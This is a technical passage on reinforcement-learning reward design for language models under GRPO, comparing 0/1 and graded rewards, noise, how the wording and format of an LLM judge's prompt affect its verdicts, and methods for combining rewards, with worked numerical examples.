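When only one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is seven times the size of each failure's, but the group's advantages are no larger overall than when four pass. Their squares add up to 8 in both cases (7 + 7 × 0.143 when one passes). Dividing by the standard deviation fixes this total for every group of eight whose rewards aren't all equal, whatever kind of reward is used. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, proves the equivalent result for a slightly different definition of the standard deviation, which gives a total of G − 1 for a group of size G.

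*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for a 0/1 reward, the group's update is the average direction that makes the passing answers more likely, minus the same average for the failing answers, all multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one answer in eight passes and 0.5 when four do, so the multiplier is smaller for a lone success.

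Large steps can still occur. The gradient that makes an answer more likely tends to be larger when the answer was improbable, and when a group has only one success, its gradient isn't averaged with those of other successes. The size of the whole update also varies, because the number of tied groups changes from batch to batch. Graded rewards can also give a single answer a large advantage. A group with one score of 0.81 and seven scores of 0.80 gives advantages of +2.65 and −0.38, the same as a group with one success and seven failures.

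### Why lower variance doesn't survive GRPO

There is a sound mathematical reason to expect steadier updates from graded rewards. Let r be a reward between 0 and 1 with mean m. Since r² is never larger than r in this range, the mean of r² is at most m. The variance is the mean of r² minus m², so

variance ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

The two sides are equal only if r² equals r for every answer, so every reward must be 0 or 1. A 0/1 reward therefore has the highest variance possible for its mean. The four graded scores in the ice example have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.05, while the maximum for that mean is 0.24.

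Lower reward variance helps only if the noise shrinks relative to the reward differences that reflect quality. Dividing every reward by ten, for example, cuts the variance by a factor of 100, but it also cuts the squared differences between good and bad answers by the same factor. Without a KL penalty or another fixed term, this has the same effect on a plain update as dividing the learning rate by ten.

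GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so they have a variance of 1 in every group whose rewards aren't all equal, and graded rewards don't lower it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates the effect of leaving out this division with 0/1 rewards. A lone success in a group of eight would get an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65, which is about a third as large.

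In a group of two, the division also removes the grading. It leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 become +1 and −1, and so do scores of 0.88 and 0.87.

### How GRPO amplifies noise

Suppose four equally good answers get similarity scores of 0.86, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.88. The standard deviation is 0.0071, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training then makes a full-size update towards one wording and away from another, even though the differences are only measurement error. A reliable 0/1 judge would pass all four answers and leave the policy unchanged.

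If the 0/1 rewards in a group of eight are not all equal, their standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, dividing by it can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. The standard deviation of graded rewards has no such lower limit. The scores in the ice example have a standard deviation 32 times that of the scores from 0.86 to 0.88, yet after the division the two groups carry equal weight. The paper proposes dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, so that groups with tiny differences in score have little influence.

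*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language models that act over many steps, proves that GRPO's division puts a lower limit on the error in a question's update. For a given amount of noise, this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so it quadruples if their standard deviation halves.

Noise can also reverse the sign of an advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models each measured reward as the true reward plus an independent random error. If an answer's true reward is one standard deviation above the average of its group of eight, errors typically as large as the spread of the true rewards give it a negative advantage about 14% of the time. Errors twice that size do so about 30% of the time. Most answers are closer to the average, so their advantages change sign more often.

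A fixed metric such as BERTScore makes a different kind of error, because it always gives the same text the same score. It tends to give certain kinds of wording scores that are too high, so sampling more answers doesn't cancel the error. The updates may even look steady while they move the policy in the wrong direction.

Wrong verdicts from a 0/1 judge also produce full-size updates. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers at random, a group of eight good answers contains at least one false failure 34% of the time. When there is exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. However, a small error can affect a 0/1 reward only if it changes the verdict, while any difference in a graded score can move the policy when the other scores are close.

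The simplest remedy is to skip the division by the group's standard deviation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropped this step because it amplified the noise in graded rewards. The change improved both the quality and the diversity of answers with a graded reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. Skipping the division also restores the lower variance of graded rewards, but it makes the range of the similarity score matter again. Score differences of 0.01 then produce advantages of about 0.01, which may be too weak against a KL penalty.

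### A theorem about rare successes

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, investigate why reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to make language models state more falsehoods. One of their explanations is a theorem about the variance of updates under a 0/1 reward. If the policy samples one answer and multiplies its reward by the direction that makes it more likely, the update is zero for a wrong answer and equals some direction d for a correct one. With a probability p of being correct, the average update is p × d, and the variance is

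p(1 − p) × |d|²

The formula implies that the variance shrinks as the pass rate p falls below 50%, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 5%. The variance relative to the square of the average update is (1 − p)/p, which rises from 1 at a pass rate of 50% to 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. When successes are rare, a single sampled answer usually gives no update and occasionally gives a large one. The theorem's conclusion that the variance is extremely high when p is small is correct only in this relative sense, and its proof includes the qualifier "relative to its mean".

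The theorem also assumes no baseline, a single direction for the correct answers, and one answer at a time, none of which holds for GRPO. Under GRPO, failures get negative advantages, so the policy learns from every answer in a group with one success.

The theorem doesn't show that graded rewards are better either. Li and Ng write that their analysis extends to any bounded reward, and they don't derive a lower variance for graded ones. In the theorem's setting, which has no baseline, a graded reward can be much worse. Suppose the policy chooses between one right and one wrong answer and has a 5% chance of choosing the right one. Its only parameter is the log-odds of the right answer. The direction is then 0.95 for the right answer and −0.05 for the wrong one.

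| Reward | Update after the right answer | Update after the wrong answer | Average update | Variance / average² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 19 |
| Graded: 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | 0.855 | −0.04 | 0.00475 | about 1,690 |

The graded reward does worse because most of it is the same for both answers. That shared part doesn't change the average update but adds a lot of variance. Subtracting a baseline removes it. GRPO already subtracts a baseline, and it gives exactly the same advantages with either reward. The theorem is therefore a good argument for using a baseline.

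Li and Ng also prove that a policy can get stuck if it always gives the same wrong answer, since every sample gets a reward of 0. A graded similarity score wouldn't help until the policy produced some different answers, because identical answers get identical scores.

One proposed method for reducing variance adds sentence-by-sentence fact checks to the 0/1 reward for the final answer, and changes the advantages of individual sentences according to the checks. It raised accuracy in mathematics and reduced false statements. However, the fact checks also gave the policy new information, so lower variance may not have caused the improvement.

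### Adding random noise to the reward

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) also blame discrete rewards for unstable training, but they give the opposite reason, that these rewards vary too little. They cite a theorem by other researchers in which the minimum time needed to improve a policy is proportional to the reward's variance raised to the power −1/3, so more variance would allow faster learning.

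This argument supports the 0/1 reward over similarity scores, because a 0/1 reward has the highest variance for any given mean. A 0/1 reward with a pass rate of 5% has a variance of 0.0475, while the similarity scores from 0.86 to 0.88 have a variance of 0.00005. Before any rescaling by GRPO, the theorem's minimum time would be about ten times as long with the similarity scores as with the 0/1 reward.

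The apparent conflict with Li and Ng comes from two meanings of "variance". One is the variance of the reward across answers, which provides the training signal that separates better answers from worse ones, and the other is the variance of the update across samples, which is noise. A graded reward can reduce both, so neither theorem alone shows which reward trains better.

Wei and colleagues report signs of unsteady training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH set. The size of the update often fell almost to zero and sometimes jumped. They attribute the near-zero updates to tied groups and the jumps to answers that suddenly became correct. They used groups of four, which tie much more often than groups of eight.

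Their remedy is to add a small random number to each reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In the main experiments, this number was drawn either from a uniform distribution between −5% and +5% of the maximum reward or from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The table shows the test accuracy with uniform noise. Geometry3K is a set of geometry problems with diagrams.

| Test | 1,000 steps, GRPO | 1,000 steps, with noise | 9,000 steps, GRPO | 9,000 steps, with noise |
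|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.70 | 89.16 | 89.07 | 90.76 |
| MATH | 47.86 | 50.02 | 48.01 | 51.96 |
| Geometry3K | 40.60 | 43.37 | 43.10 | 44.36 |

The noise also improved results for four other models and three other training algorithms, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. The size of each gain is less certain because the paper reports no repeated runs. If errors on the test questions were independent between runs, the standard error of the difference at 9,000 steps would be about 1.2 points for GSM8K, 1.0 for MATH and 2.9 for Geometry3K. Only the MATH gain is clearly larger than its standard error.

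The noise is unrelated to the answers, so the gain, whatever its cause, can't come from finer judgements of quality. Suppose four correct answers each have a reward of 1, and the noise changes these rewards to 1.03, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.97. The advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the tied group now produces a full-size update in a random direction. In a group with two passes and two failures, the same amount of noise changes the advantages only slightly.

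This also helps explain why the updates look steadier with noise. The noise replaces zero updates with random ones, which makes the updates more even in size but no more informative. The paper proves that the noise adds variance and leaves the average update unchanged, although the proof doesn't include GRPO's division. Wei and colleagues suggest that the noise helps by encouraging the policy to explore. That is possible, but it doesn't support using BERTScore, because BERTScore's errors, unlike random noise, don't average out to zero.

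The GSM8K results, including their wide swings, are also a poor test of 0/1 rewards because the reward had five parts. One part gave 2 points for a correct answer. Another gave an eighth of a point for each of four format markers and subtracted a thousandth of a point for each extra character after the answer. GRPO could therefore favor some answers over others even when all of them were correct.

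The paper includes two further comparisons, but neither is reliable because at least one row probably has the wrong figures. In the first, a graded reward model replaced the rule-based reward, and the policy reached 88.21% on GSM8K after 9,000 steps, below the 89.07% in the table above. Adding noise to the graded reward made almost no difference. In the second, filtering out tied groups as in *DAPO* gave 88.01%, against 88.21% for ordinary GRPO. The figures for ordinary GRPO in the second comparison are identical, at every step, to those for the reward model in the first, and they differ from the main GRPO results.

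### Swings in small models

*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* compared a similarity reward with a 0/1 reward on five short tasks. A larger model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the reference answers, and GPT-2 learned from 100,000 sampled answers per task under each reward. The similarity reward took the cosine between the whole-text vectors of the sampled and reference answers, set negative values to 0, and raised the result to the fourth power. The 0/1 reward required an exact match on four tasks and a passed template check on the fifth, which was rewriting happy sentences as sad ones.

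The average 0/1 reward stayed close to zero on every task. The table compares how the similarity reward progressed with how the policy behaved under the 0/1 reward.

| Task | Average similarity reward by the end | Policy under the 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing colours | Sharp rise, then slow gains | Entropy swings widely; policy change alternates between plateaus and jumps |
| Giving antonyms | 0.7 to 0.8 | Entropy stays high; policy changes little |
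| Naming categories | 0.35 to 0.5 | Entropy repeatedly crashes and spikes; large jumps in policy change |
| Copying sentences | 0.6 to 0.8 | Entropy is high at the end; occasional large jumps in policy change |
| Making sentences sad | About 0.4 | Entropy stays very high; policy change is erratic |

The wide swings in entropy occurred on two of the five tasks. On the sentence-rewriting task, entropy under the similarity reward instead fell almost to zero, and the policy settled on a nearly fixed way of answering.

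The training method makes these swings hard to interpret. The experiments left out PPO's clipping and used only a weak KL penalty so that the policy could respond more directly to the similarity reward. The 0/1 runs used the same settings, which may not suit a 0/1 reward. With clipping, those runs might have been steadier.

The 0/1 runs also had almost no successes to learn from. If the policy succeeds once in a thousand answers, a batch of 50 contains a success only about 5% of the time. In the other batches, once the value model has learned to predict a reward of zero, the advantages are close to zero too. The update then comes mainly from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more words. The bonus had a coefficient of 0.01, 200 times the initial coefficient of the KL penalty. This could explain the high entropy on three of the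 tasks. The experiment shows that a policy can't learn much from a reward it hardly ever receives, but it doesn't show that 0/1 rewards are unstable when the policy sometimes succeeds.

The value model has a flaw that could affect training with either reward. According to the appendix, it predicts the reward from the last token of the answer, so its prediction can depend on the answer itself. Subtracting that prediction may remove some of the difference between good and bad answers, which an ordinary baseline would preserve. The paper also defines policy change inconsistently. In the main text, the KL divergence compares successive policies, but in the appendix's algorithm it compares the policy with a frozen model. A jump in the plotted value could therefore mean either a sudden large step or a policy far from where it started.

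The two rewards aren't comparable. An average 0/1 reward of 0.4 means that 40% of the answers were correct, but an average similarity reward of 0.4 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.80 and doesn't show how many were correct. The paper gives no exact-match accuracy for the policies trained on similarity rewards, so it is unclear how much they improved at the tasks. It also mentions no repeated runs or random seeds, so the differences in steadiness could be partly due to chance.

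The 0/1 reward came from a strict automatic check. On the sentence-rewriting task, a person or a model judge could have accepted many sad sentences that failed the template check. The policy would then have succeeded more often, even with a 0/1 reward.

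## How the wording of a judge's instructions changes the reward

A judge can be more flexible than a template check, but someone has to specify which answers it should accept. Advocates of graded similarity consider this a weakness because a small change in the instructions might change the reward.

A judge can give the same answer different scores if the trainer rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, or changes its format, for example by showing two answers in a different order or asking for a critique before the verdict. The score can also change if the trainer asks the same judge again or switches to a different judge model. If an experiment doesn't separate these causes, researchers can mistake the effects of the others for effects of the wording.

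### Rewording the same request

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how rewording the instructions affected 25 model judges. Its benchmark has 880 items from existing human-labelled collections. Each item comes with two instructions meant to ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

Each judge answers each version of the instructions twice, which shows how often its answer changes even when the wording stays the same. For example, when Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries, its ratings matched 99.8% of the time under identical instructions and 79.2% of the time across two wordings. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points. The table gives the average drop for each task.

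| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Checking a statement's accuracy | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on the task, because an inconsistent judge's agreement has less room to fall. Several judges come from the same developer and may share training data. After allowing for this, only the losses for coherence and accuracy are clearly above two points, the smallest loss the study treats as practically important.

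Coherence was the only task with a five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its rating. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted marks of 4 and 5 as a pass and lower marks as a fail, the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. This doesn't mean that judges are more reliable when they give 0/1 verdicts, because a judge's opinion of an answer can change a lot without changing the verdict.

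The effect of rewording also depends on the judge. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points after rewording and Llama 3 8B lost 33.2. The study compared three model sizes only in the Qwen3 family, where larger models weren't consistently less affected.

No independent judges checked that the study's paired instructions ask for the same judgement, so some of the loss could come from small differences in meaning. The study also measures only consistency, so a judge that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings gets a perfect score.

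### Wording, answer order and chance

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, collected over a million verdicts from six judges comparing pairs of answers on three benchmarks. The researchers used many wordings of the same request, showed the answers in both orders, and repeated each combination several times.

This design separates disagreement between verdicts that comes from chance from disagreement that comes from wording. Suppose one judge chooses between answers A and B at random, with equal probability, under every wording. A second judge always chooses A under half of the wordings and always chooses B under the rest. Each judge chooses A half of the time, so two of its verdicts, picked at random, disagree with probability 0.5. This disagreement comes entirely from chance for the first judge and entirely from wording for the second.

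With only a few repeats, chance can look like an effect of wording. If the first judge answers four times under each wording, it will choose A three or four times under some wordings and once or never under others. Feng and colleagues remove this error by using agreement between separate calls with identical prompts. The correction lowered the part due to wording from 0.025 to 0.005 for Qwen3.6 and from 0.019 to 0.018 for Gemma 3, which reversed the order of the two models.

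The study also lowered the judges' sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The table shows the result for Qwen3.6-27B on 40 pairs of answers with 48 wordings of the instructions.

| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Answer order | 0.055 | 0.178 |

Lowering the temperature made the judge almost perfectly repeatable, but it also made the wording matter nearly five times as much. This can happen even when the judge's preferences are slight. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 it chooses A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At 0.2, these probabilities become 88% and 12%, and at 0 they become 100% and 0%, so the verdict depends entirely on the wording. The effect of wording also rose for a second judge, Gemma 4, and the study confirmed both increases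 on new items and new wordings.

At temperature 0, answer order accounted for over three times as much of Qwen's disagreement as wording did. A trainer can avoid the effect of order by having the judge score each answer separately, but Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, describe judges that prefer one answer in a direct comparison and give the other a higher score when they see each alone. They trained a judge to be more consistent across formats and less influenced by order and length, which raised its agreement with human annotations from 69.6% to 76.8%.

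### Repeated marks from one judge

Feng and colleagues studied verdicts that choose between answers. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) studied graded marks in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*. They took 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a collection of questions and answers with human ratings, and had two small models rate each answer 30 times for helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity. The marks varied widely for some answers and barely at all for others.

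The study then drew marks at random from this collection and measured the largest error in any answer's average. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness marks, the largest error was 0.41 points with 50 draws per answer and 0.29 with 100, so it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws. By the same rule, the largest error with a single mark per answer would be about 2.9 points, though this is a rough estimate because marks can't go beyond the ends of the scale. Most of the thousand answers have much smaller errors than the largest. When the study gave more draws to the answers with the most variable marks, 50,000 draws in total did about as well as 100,000 spread evenly.

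Errors of this kind differ between the answers in a GRPO group, so subtracting the group's average doesn't remove them. The answer with the highest mark is also more likely to be one whose marks vary unusually widely. Averaging repeated marks reduces the problem, but each extra mark requires another call to the judge.

### Which changes reach the policy

A changed score affects GRPO only if it changes the advantages. Suppose a judge assesses the quality of four answers as 0.42, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.58. A graded judge reports these numbers, while a 0/1 judge passes every answer that reaches its pass mark. The instructions "pass good answers" and "pass only clearly good answers" could easily lead to different pass marks. The table shows the advantages.

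| Quality | Graded | Pass mark 0.50 | Pass mark 0.55 | Pass mark 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | −1.37 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 0.48 | −0.34 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 0.52 | +0.34 | +1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 0.58 | +1.37 | +1 | +1.73 | 0 |

Raising the pass mark from 0.50 to 0.55 reduces the number of passing answers from two to one, so training discourages the third answer instead of reinforcing it. At 0.60, no answer passes and all get the same reward.

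Suppose rewording makes the graded judge harsher and more cautious, so that it reports 0.1 plus half of each quality. The scores become 0.31, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.39. The advantages stay exactly the same, as they do after any shift or stretch of all the scores. The formula in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation for numerical stability, so a stretch cancels almost exactly. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, only a shift cancels.

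This is a benefit of graded similarity scores over 0/1 verdicts, but a judge that gives graded marks has it too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, rescales a model judge's marks from 1–5 to 0–1. GRPO would compute the same advantages from the original marks.

A shift in scores doesn't cancel if the end of the scale keeps some of them from moving the full amount. If the judge starts scoring one point higher on a five-point scale, scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 3, 4, 5 and 5. The best two answers now tie, and the second-best answer's advantage doubles from 0.45 to 0.90.

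The pass mark has a larger effect when most answers have similar quality. If the quality of the policy's answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the share of groups of eight that tie is as follows.

| Pass mark | Answers that pass | Groups that tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 4.8% | 68% |

A strict prompt can therefore waste most of the groups early in training. If the policy's average quality rises to 0.60, the same prompt passes half of the answers and hardly any groups tie. With a lenient prompt, by contrast, groups tie more often as the policy improves.

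Rewording the judge's instructions can give a worse answer a higher reward than a better one if it changes the order of the judge's scores, for example by giving more weight to detail and less to brevity. Moving the pass mark never does this. Reordering harms graded scores as well. If the best two answers in the example swap scores, their graded advantages swap too, while a 0/1 judge with a pass mark of 0.50 still passes both. If the middle two answers swap, their graded advantages each change by 0.69 and their 0/1 advantages each change by 2.

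The losses that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured don't distinguish between these cases. If a new wording raised every summary's mark by one point, their measure would show complete disagreement, even though GRPO would compute the same advantages.

If a trainer uses one judge prompt throughout a run, poor wording acts as a constant bias and doesn't by itself make successive updates oscillate. Alternating between prompts could cause oscillation. If the pass mark switched between 0.50 and 0.55 from batch to batch, the third answer's advantage would alternate between +1 and −0.58.

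### Training the same policy with different judges

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how a judge's instructions affect training. The researchers trained small policies with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. A model judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted share of the criteria the answer met. The researchers varied whether the judge wrote a critique before its true-or-false verdict, after it, or not at all. The table gives the trained policies' average scores on one set of science questions, assigned by a larger judge not used in training.

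| Policy | Training judge | Critique first | No critique | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.302 | 0.340 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.334 | 0.332 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.522 | 0.515 | 0.521 |

Standard deviations over repeated runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.009, so the differences in the first row are too large to be noise. Asking the small judge for its verdict first helped the Qwen2.5 policy more than replacing that judge with a much larger one. With the larger judge, the format made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then give a verdict to match it.

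The study also compared true-or-false verdicts with marks from 0 to 10. The marks produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they weren't consistently more accurate. This makes it risky to predict training results from tests of a judge on fixed answers. The study tested strict, neutral and lenient versions of the verdict instructions only on fixed answers. Varying the strictness in this way is similar to moving the pass mark.

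Changing the judge model sometimes has little effect. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three judges, keeping the questions, criteria, starting policy and training settings the same. The policies were of comparable quality, and a judge with 32 billion parameters did about as well as one with 235 billion. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a large difference between small judges that reasoned before scoring and those that didn't. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned rising rewards, but a stronger judge's scores for them fell very low. The decline was less severe with the reasoning judges.

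None of these experiments trains the same policy under judge prompts that differ only in wording. *From Preference Data to Personalization* comes close, with 41 GRPO runs that share their training settings, but each experimental condition has its own marking criteria, so differences between the runs wouldn't isolate the effect of wording. The evidence on rewording comes from evaluation studies, which show that it makes verdicts unstable but don't show whether it makes training unstable too.

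Training can still work when a judge's verdicts are unstable. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using a checker that reversed 10% of its verdicts. Two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement obtained with an accurate checker. If the reversals are random, a right answer receives 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the reward still favours right answers.

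A checker that tested only the answer's format kept just 16% to 30% of the improvement. Its errors are systematic because it rewards every well-formatted wrong answer. A judge at temperature 0 also tends to repeat its errors, so Hou's result for reversed verdicts is less reassuring when the judge prompt is badly worded.

### Human judges

People also disagree about quality, and they use rating scales differently. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested two ways of collecting feedback on 800 German-to-English machine translations. Sixteen people rated single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others picked the better of two translations or stated no preference.

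The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Feedback | Agreement between people | Agreement with own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardised for each person | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Choices between pairs | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Agreement between people was low with both methods. People seemed more consistent with their own earlier answers when they chose between pairs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Standardising each person's ratings, as GRPO does with a group's rewards, removes differences in strictness. This raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about how to use the scale. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised agreement further, to 0.51.

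A strict rater who scores a whole GRPO group gives the same advantages as a lenient rater with the same preferences. If different raters score different answers in a group, the advantages reflect the raters' strictness as well as the answers' quality. Standardising each rater's scores beforehand reduces this, but it can't recover the distinctions lost when a strict rater fails every answer.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained models to predict the feedback. A model trained on standardised ratings ranked translations more accurately than one trained on choices between pairs. Using predicted ratings as a reward improved a translation system by more than one BLEU point on a 100-point scale. An earlier attempt to train on 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shop had failed, which its researchers blamed on unreliable ratings. These results are old and come from small translation networks,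 but they show that a policy can learn from graded human feedback even when people often disagree.

Raters said it was hard to weigh different kinds of error and to rate long sentences with a few serious mistakes. More detailed instructions could specify how much each kind of error should count. However, the study compared rating formats, not different instructions for the same format, so it doesn't show how much the wording affects raters.

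### The settings of a similarity score

A trainer using BERTScore has to choose settings instead of writing a judge prompt: the encoder, which of its layers to take the vectors from, whether to give rare words more weight, and whether to rescale the result. Rescaling doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, but changing the encoder, the layer or the word weights affects some matches more than others, so it can change which answer scores highest.

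The reference answer probably matters most, because answers that resemble it score higher. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for two candidates. Reference 1, "The patient should take five tablets each day", and reference 2, "The right daily dose is five pills", are both correct.

| Candidate | Correct | Reference 1 | Reference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient takes five tablets each day." | Yes | 0.80 | 0.29 |
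| "The right daily dose is nine pills." | No | 0.13 | 0.86 |

Replacing one correct reference with another reverses the ranking, so GRPO would now reinforce the wrong dose. BERTScore would narrow these gaps but might not close them. Using several references, as Chang and colleagues did with BLEU, makes the score depend less on any one reference's phrasing.

A similarity score avoids some of the judge's problems because it gives the same result every time and has no answer order to swap. But the trainer needs a reference for every question, often thousands in total, while a single judge prompt can serve all the questions. A badly worded prompt can therefore distort the reward on every question, whereas a badly chosen reference affects only its own. Testing a few versions of the prompt on a sample of answers with known quality takes far less work than checking every reference. Judges that compare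 answers with a reference solution, like the one that marked the Greek exams, depend on both the prompt and the reference.

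## Adding 0/1 and graded rewards together

A trainer who doesn't fully trust either a judge or a similarity score can add the two together. Usually the 0/1 part covers something an answer either gets right or doesn't, such as the format or the final result, and the graded part covers quality. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of this kind to train models to call external tools. A well-formed output earned 1 and a malformed one 0, and a graded score from −3 to 3 measured how closely the tool names and parameters matched the correct call.

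Adding a 0/1 reward can also correct a fault that a graded reward encourages. *PoLi-RL* (2025) trains a model to rate how similar two sentences are. If the reward depends only on how close the rating is to the correct one, the model can limit its errors by choosing ratings in the middle of the scale, so the method adds a 0/1 reward with a quarter of the graded reward's weight. In their study of exam explanations, Pappone and colleagues summed the two kinds of reward without weights.

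The objection to adding 0/1 and graded rewards together is that they push the policy in different directions and make its updates oscillate. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen.

### How one verdict can reverse an update

Suppose the policy writes four answers, A to D, with BERTScores of 0.84, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86, and each answer's reward is its BERTScore plus a judge's 0/1 verdict. The table shows GRPO's advantages if the judge passes only A, and if it fails all four.

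| Answer | Similarity | Sum if only A passes | Advantage | Sum if all fail | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 1.84 | +1.73 | 0.84 | −1.52 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.55 | 0.88 | +1.18 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.58 | 0.87 | +0.51 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.60 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Changing one verdict turns a strong push towards A into a strong push away from it. When the verdicts differ, they almost entirely determine the update, because their variance (0.1875) is more than 800 times that of the similarity scores (0.00022). When all the verdicts are the same, they cancel out, and GRPO scales the small differences in similarity up into full-sized advantages. A's advantage would therefore also be −1.52 if all four answers passed. The similarity score matters most on very hard and very easy questions, because identical verdicts are common there.

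Neither reward alone would reverse A's update. A's advantage is +1.73 or 0 with the verdict alone, and always −1.52 with similarity alone. But 0/1 rewards can cause reversals in other groups. If A and B both pass, each has an advantage of +1, but if the judge fails A instead, A's advantage drops to −0.58. Adding a similarity score also creates reversals in groups where the 0/1 reward would have left the policy unchanged.

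This is harmful when the judge is inconsistent. Suppose the judge passes A half of the time and always fails the others. When the verdict is the only reward, A's advantage averages +0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.87. Adding the graded score lowers the average to +0.11 and raises the standard deviation to 1.63, about 15 times the average.

The reversal depends on the two parts of the reward disagreeing about A. If A's similarity were 0.90 instead of 0.84, its advantage would be +1.52 even when the judge failed all four answers. A reversal for one answer is also not enough to make the policy oscillate. A batch contains many questions, and if verdicts change independently, most of their effects average out. For the policy to oscillate, many of the changes would have to push it in the same direction in one batch and in the opposite direction in the next.

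### Weighting and separate normalisation

The obvious remedy is to give the similarity score less weight. If v is the verdict, s the similarity score and w the weight, the reward becomes

r = v + w × s

When all the verdicts in a group are the same, however, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels w, so A's advantage is still −1.52 with a weight of 0.1 or even 0.001. The weight only matters when the verdicts differ, and in those groups the similarity score already had almost no influence.

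Trainers can also normalise each part before adding, as in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*. *GDPO* and *MO-GRPO* (2025) propose the same step:

A_i = w_v × (v_i − mean(v)) / std(v) + w_s × (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s)

A reward that gives every response in a group the same score contributes zero. *GDPO* then standardises the combined advantages over the whole batch, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows the problem with plain sums in an example with three rewards, where one large-scale reward supplies 91% of the total that GRPO uses to scale the advantages.

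The next table shows how several methods treat answer A. The values for separate normalisation leave out the batch step. The gate, described below, counts similarity only for answers that pass.

| Method | Only A passes | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +1.73 | −1.52 |
| Sum with w = 0.1 | +1.73 | −1.52 |
| Sum, without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.73 | −0.02 |
| Separate normalisation, equal weights of 1 | +0.21 | −1.52 |
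| Separate normalisation, similarity weight 0.25 | +1.35 | −0.38 |
| Gate | +1.73 | 0 |

With equal weights, separate normalisation makes one thing worse. When only A passes, B's advantage is +0.61, almost three times A's, even though the judge failed B. But the weights now also take effect in tied groups, where a similarity weight of 0.25 cuts the push against A to a quarter of its former size.

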